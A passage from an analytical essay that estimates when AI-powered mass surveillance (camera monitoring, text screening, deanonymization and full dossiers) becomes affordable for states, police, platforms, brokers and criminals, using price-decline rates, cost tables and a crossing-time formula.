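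He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 to process. The total for 100 million cameras is $31.5 billion, which he rounds to $30 billion. He then assumes the price falls tenfold each year, which would cut the total to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. He concludes that by 2030 watching the whole country might cost the government less than remodeling the White House.

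The multiplication is right, but the total is sensitive to what goes into it:

| Change to Patel's sum | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 258 tokens per frame, the low end for Google's models | $8.1 billion |
| A 50% batch discount | $15.8 billion |
| A 100-token note on each frame, at $0.40 per million tokens written | $44 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| One frame every second, skipping the 95% in which nothing moves (assumed) | $15.8 billion |
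| China's cameras instead of America's | $189 billion |

The frame rate is the weakest assumption. In the ten seconds between frames, a walker covers about 14 meters and a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 134, so many people and most cars would not appear in any frame. But many cameras film empty corridors and parking lots, and simple motion-detection software could discard most of those frames before a model processes them.

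Patel's price of 0.01 cents per frame is cautiously high. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, cites a calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that a Google model could analyze his 68,000 photographs for $1.68, or 0.0025 cents each. Stanley also puts the cost of analyzing video at roughly 10 cents an hour. That comes to $88 billion a year for 100 million cameras, but it covers ten times as many frames as Patel's estimate because Google's models normally sample video once a second.

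Patel gives no source for the 100 million cameras. The research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that the United States would have about 85 million by 2021, so the number is plausible. But shops, offices and households own most of them, so the government would have to obtain their feeds. The calculation matters more for China, where the state runs many of the cameras. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) puts the number there at over 600 million. Reading all of their frames at Patel's price would cost nearly as much as China reported spending on public security in the early 2020s.

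The American plan would use 10 billion tokens a second, twice the 5 billion that all providers now process, according to an estimate Epoch AI cites. There are probably enough chips to do this. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could read about 160 billion tokens a second in short requests, so the cameras would use about 6% of that capacity.

### Testing the tenfold fall

On average, the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen even faster than Patel assumes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman (2026),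 in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that prices have fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

The decline slows over time, which that average doesn't show. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by task. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

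Models have long been able to describe a camera frame, so the price of doing so should fall at the slower end of these ranges. List prices since March 2026 support this. If prices fell tenfold a year, Patel's 10 cents per million tokens should have dropped to about 2 cents by November, but the cheapest seller in the earlier price table still charged 9 cents. Willison's calculation, from December 2024, used a Google model that cost less than 4 cents. Models at a given price have improved since then, and some smaller, cheaper model may match the one Patel had in mind, but a buyer who only wants frames described has saved little.

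Even so, his 2030 date could survive a much slower decline. The ballroom that President Trump began adding to the White House in 2025 had a reported price of about $400 million, which can stand in for Patel's remodeling. Starting from $31.5 billion in March 2026, the camera plan would reach that price as follows:

| Yearly fall in price | Cost in March 2030 | When it falls below $400 million |
|---|---|---|
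| 10-fold, as Patel assumes | $3 million | Early 2028 |
| 4.7-fold, the rate two years after an ability appears | $65 million | Early 2029 |
| 3-fold, the slow case | $390 million | Early 2030 |
| 1.7-fold, the rate for the weakest models | $3.8 billion | 2034 |
| 1.5-fold, from better chips alone | $6.4 billion | 2037 |

The last row assumes that algorithms stop improving and sellers stop cutting their margins. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Patel is right about 2030 only if prices fall at least threefold a year, and the price lists since March don't show such a fall for this kind of work.

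### Earlier and rival forecasts

Fifteen years earlier, Villasenor (2011) made the same kind of argument about storage. *Recording Everything* predicted that authoritarian governments would soon be able to record nearly everything their citizens said or did. Disk prices had dropped tenfold about every four years since 1980, to five cents per gigabyte, and Villasenor assumed the trend would continue. The cost of storing a year of every phone call in Syria would then fall from $2.5 million in 2011 to $25,000 in 2020. The cost of storing a year of high-resolution video from the 500,000 cameras planned for the Chinese city of Chongqing would fall from $300 million to $3 million.

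Disk prices then fell more slowly than Villasenor expected. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* reports that the cloud storage company paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte for its drives in 2009 and 1.4 cents in November 2022. Prices therefore fell by a factor of about 1.17 a year, compared with the 1.78 he expected. A crisis in Thailand's disk industry began in the second half of 2011, just before he published, and disrupted prices into 2013.

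At 1.4 cents, Syria's calls would cost about $690,000 a year to store and Chongqing's video about $83 million, both roughly 28 times his forecasts for 2020. If prices kept falling at Backblaze's rate, the cost of storing the city's video would fall to $3 million around 2040.

The error mattered for Chongqing's video but hardly at all for Syria's phone calls, because a government could already afford the $2.5 million for the calls in 2011. Mali's Lakana 360, which takes in voice calls from all three of the country's mobile networks, is close to what Villasenor described. Text screens already cost so little that, as with Syria's calls, an error in the predicted rate of price decline barely changes when they become affordable. When dossiers on everyone become affordable depends almost entirely on the price trend continuing, as it did for Chongqing's video.

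Storage also limits Patel's plan. Saving a 100-token note on every frame would cost less than $2 million a year at Backblaze's 2022 price, but keeping the footage itself, at the quality Villasenor assumed, would cost about $16.6 billion a year for 100 million cameras. An agency that wanted to review the original video would therefore still face a large storage bill even after running the model became nearly free.

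Amodei treats profiling people from purchased records as already possible, in a warning quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). This doesn't contradict Patel's forecast, because reading records that an agency has bought costs thousands of times less than watching every camera. Patel also thinks the best models of early 2027 may be capable of enabling mass surveillance, and that open models will match them by late 2027 or 2028. If open models lag by four to ten months, they would catch up in the second half of 2027.

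Lermen and colleagues think "moderately resourced adversaries" can already run their deanonymization pipeline, and that future models will let nearly every attacker run it unless someone prevents this, but they don't say when. The costs in the rest of this section suggest they are right about attacks on chosen targets, but search fees could keep attacks on whole populations out of poorer attackers' reach for much longer.

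### Solving for the date

The crossing time is how long an actor has to wait until an attack fits its budget. Let M be the model cost of one yearly pass today, K the yearly costs that do not fall, B the yearly budget and r the factor by which model prices fall each year. After t years, the pass costs M ÷ rᵗ + K. Setting this equal to B gives:

t = ln(M ÷ (B − K)) ÷ ln(r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If M + K is below B, the actor has already crossed the threshold. If K is at least B, the equation has no solution, because the actor would run out of money even if models were free.

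At $100 each, dossiers on 270 million adults would cost $27 billion, which is 27 times a budget of $1 billion. Paleka and colleagues did not break down the $100, so every breakdown below is an assumption.

| Share of each $100 that never falls | Fixed cost of the pass | Wait at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 3.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| $1 | $270 million | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
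| $3 | $810 million | 4.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| $3.50 | $945 million | 5.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| $10 | $2.7 billion | Never | Never | Never |

The first dollar of fixed cost per person adds only a few weeks or months to the wait. The wait then grows quickly as the fixed cost approaches $3.70, which is the whole budget divided by 270 million people. At 1 cent per search, $3.70 pays for 370 searches, and an agent could easily make that many while compiling 12,800 words and a dozen photographs. An agency might therefore be unable to afford full dossiers on everyone while it pays someone else for each search. An agency with its own search index would have a much lower fixed cost, though it would have to build the index first.

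The 30-fold column probably overstates the price drop for waits longer than a year. If the quarterly fall that Roodman and Bye measured shrinks evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, the price drops roughly 300-fold. It would drop 900-fold at 30-fold a year, and 100-fold at tenfold a year. The price of a new ability such as dossier writing should therefore fall at a rate between the middle and fast cases.

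### Dates for six kinds of actor

Applying the formula to other actors requires a population and a spending limit for each. The spending limits are assumptions based on the budgets and earnings discussed earlier. The lags are the ranges drawn from earlier surveillance technologies, and the range for private firms is also used for criminals.

| Actor | People covered | Yearly spending limit | Limit per person | Adoption lag |
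|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large intelligence service | 270 million US adults | $1 billion, about 1% of US intelligence spending | $3.70 | 1 to 3 years |
| Mid-sized state | 55 million British adults | $69 million, 1% of the UK agencies' spending | $1.25 | 1 to 3 years |
| Police force | 1 million adults in a large city | $130,000, the limit used to date earlier police technologies | 13 cents | 3 to 8 years |
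| Advertising platform | 3.64 billion daily users | $2.6 billion, 1% of Meta's revenue | 70 cents | 0 to 2 years |
| Data broker | 270 million US adults | $5.4 million, a tenth of average earnings per adult | 2 cents | 0 to 2 years |
| Criminal group | Anyone it can reach | Half the expected income from a romance scam | 10 cents | 0 to 2 years |

The next table gives the crossing time from December 2026 at each of the three decline rates, followed by the period in which routine use would begin after the adoption lag. The figures for naming an account's owner are based on 7 cents of GPT-6.1 Terra tokens per attempt, plus 20 searches at a constant price of 0.5 to 1.4 cents each. The figures for full dossiers treat $1 of every $100 as search and data fees that never fall, except for a platform with its own search index and data, which doesn't pay them.

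| Actor | Text screen of everyone | One attempt per person to name an account's owner | Full dossier on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large intelligence service | Already crossed; routine 2025–2027 | Already crossed; routine 2027–2029 | 1.1 to 3.3 years; routine 2029–2033 |
| Mid-sized state | Already crossed; routine 2025–2027 | Already crossed; routine 2027–2029 | 1.8 to 5.4 years; routine 2029–2035 |
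| Police force | Already crossed; routine 2027–2032 | 0.3 to 0.8 years with the cheapest searches, otherwise never; routine 2030–2035 | Never |
| Advertising platform | Already crossed; routine by 2026 | Seldom needed, since most users sign up with their own details | 1.5 to 4.5 years; routine 2028–2033 |
| Data broker | Already crossed if it holds the text; routine by 2026 | Never | Never |
| Criminal group | Already crossed if it holds the text; routine by 2026 | Never | Never |

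The dates for text screens count from December 2024, when cheap models about as good as GPT-4o came on sale, and the dates for naming accounts count from 2026. "Routine" means that this kind of actor could be using the attack regularly by the given date if it wanted to and the law allowed it. A European advertising platform would have trouble meeting the legal condition, and an American police force might have no way to collect a million people's posts.

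"Never" applies only to covering everybody, since brokers and criminals can still compile dossiers one at a time. Even the large service has little reason to wait until 2028 or later for full coverage, because a staged search already gives it dossiers on the people it cares about most. When it can afford dossiers on everyone, it will mostly gain information about people who don't interest it now.

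Bulk matching could change the entries for brokers and criminals, since it costs about 2 cents per person, close to what a broker could spend. But the broker would need both collections of profiles, and nobody has tried the method at that scale.

### What moves the dates most

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the large service's plan to compile full dossiers. The starting assumptions are that prices fall tenfold each year and each dossier has a fixed cost of $1, which gives a wait of 1.6 years.

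| Uncertainty, largest effect first | Change | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that do not fall | $4 of each $100 instead of $1 | Never |
| Share of the budget | 0.1% instead of 1% | Never |
| Yearly fall in price | 3-fold, or 1.7-fold | 3.3 years, or 6.8 years |
| Adoption lag | 1 to 3 years between affordability and routine use | 2.6 to 4.6 years until routine use |
| Depth of the dossier | $16 instead of $100 | 0.7 years |
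| Chip shortage | Model prices four times as high | 2.2 years |
| Budget growth | Twice the money | 1.2 years |

Fixed costs and the budget share rank highest because they can keep an actor from ever being able to afford the attack. With 0.1% of US intelligence spending, a service would have 37 cents per adult, which wouldn't cover the assumed $1 per adult for searches and data. The $1 billion in the example is about 1% of that spending, which is generous because very few surveillance programs have received that much.

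Growth in the overall budget matters much less than falling model prices. US intelligence spending doubled from about $40 billion a year in the late 1990s to $80 billion in 2020, according to Brown University's Watson Institute. At the tenfold rate, two decades of budget growth at that pace would bring the date forward by about five months.

A chip shortage would delay dossiers more than text screens. Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of large models, particularly for requests with long inputs, while everyday users move to smaller models. A dossier agent that carries its notes and search results through many steps makes such requests, whereas a text screen can run at night on the smallest models.

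For police forces, timing depends most on the adoption lag. Its five-year range is wider than any effect model prices have on when a force could run a text screen, which a city force can already do for about $5,400 per million adults. Data access matters next most, because a force that pays 12 cents or more per person for posts spends nearly all of its spending limit before it pays for a model to read them.

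Errors affect whether an attack is worth buying, but cost formulas don't account for them. If recall at population scale turns out far below the extrapolations, services might never try to identify everyone, even once they can afford to.

### Signs to watch

Several observations over the next few years would show which of these dates to move:

- **The token cost of naming an account.** An attempt that uses 7 cents of tokens now should cost 0.7 cents by December 2027 at the middle rate and 2.3 cents at the slow one. If it still costs more than 2.3 cents, the dates for full dossiers are too early.
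- **A breakdown of what dossiers cost.** If researchers repeat the comparison with private investigators and list search and data fees separately, they will settle the largest uncertainty. Fixed costs above $3.70 would rule out full dossiers on all US adults for $1 billion a year.
- **The price of a search.** A fall from today's $5 to $14 per 1,000 to $1 would let police forces and criminals try to name everyone they could reach, with 20 searches costing 2 cents, once tokens get a little cheaper. If search engines close to automated users instead, those actors will fall further behind governments.
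- **A test against a million accounts.** The extrapolations put recall at 35% to 45% in a pool that size. A result below 10% would mean that naming whole populations is mostly wasted money.
- **Standing watches over city cameras.** Intelligence officers in at least one European country can already search city video in plain language for behavior, such as two men passing a bag, according to Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*. Patel's forecast would gain support if an agency had a model describe every feed continuously instead of answering such queries.
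- **Purchases that cover everybody.** Salon (2026) reports that the FBI's director confirmed to Congress on March 18 that the bureau buys Americans' location histories from data brokers. A contract for the posts or messages of a whole population would be a stronger sign.
- **New uses of models on secret networks.** The Pentagon's May agreements, with eight companies by the count in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, already cover classified networks. OpenAI's leadership has promised to announce any work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, according to Windows on Theory, so such an announcement would be an unusually visible sign.
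- **Provider reports on mass deanonymization.** The same OpenAI researcher wants companies to track and report this risk as they do cyberattacks and biological weapons. Regular figures would show whether operators are moving from lists of known dissidents to whole populations, at least on models that providers host.

The absence of a scandal would be weak evidence against the forecast. If a service began screening everyone's text in 2026 and hid it for as long as the NSA hid its bulk collection of phone records, the public would not find out until 2038. Public price tests and contracts will therefore show whether such a program is affordable long before the public learns whether one exists.
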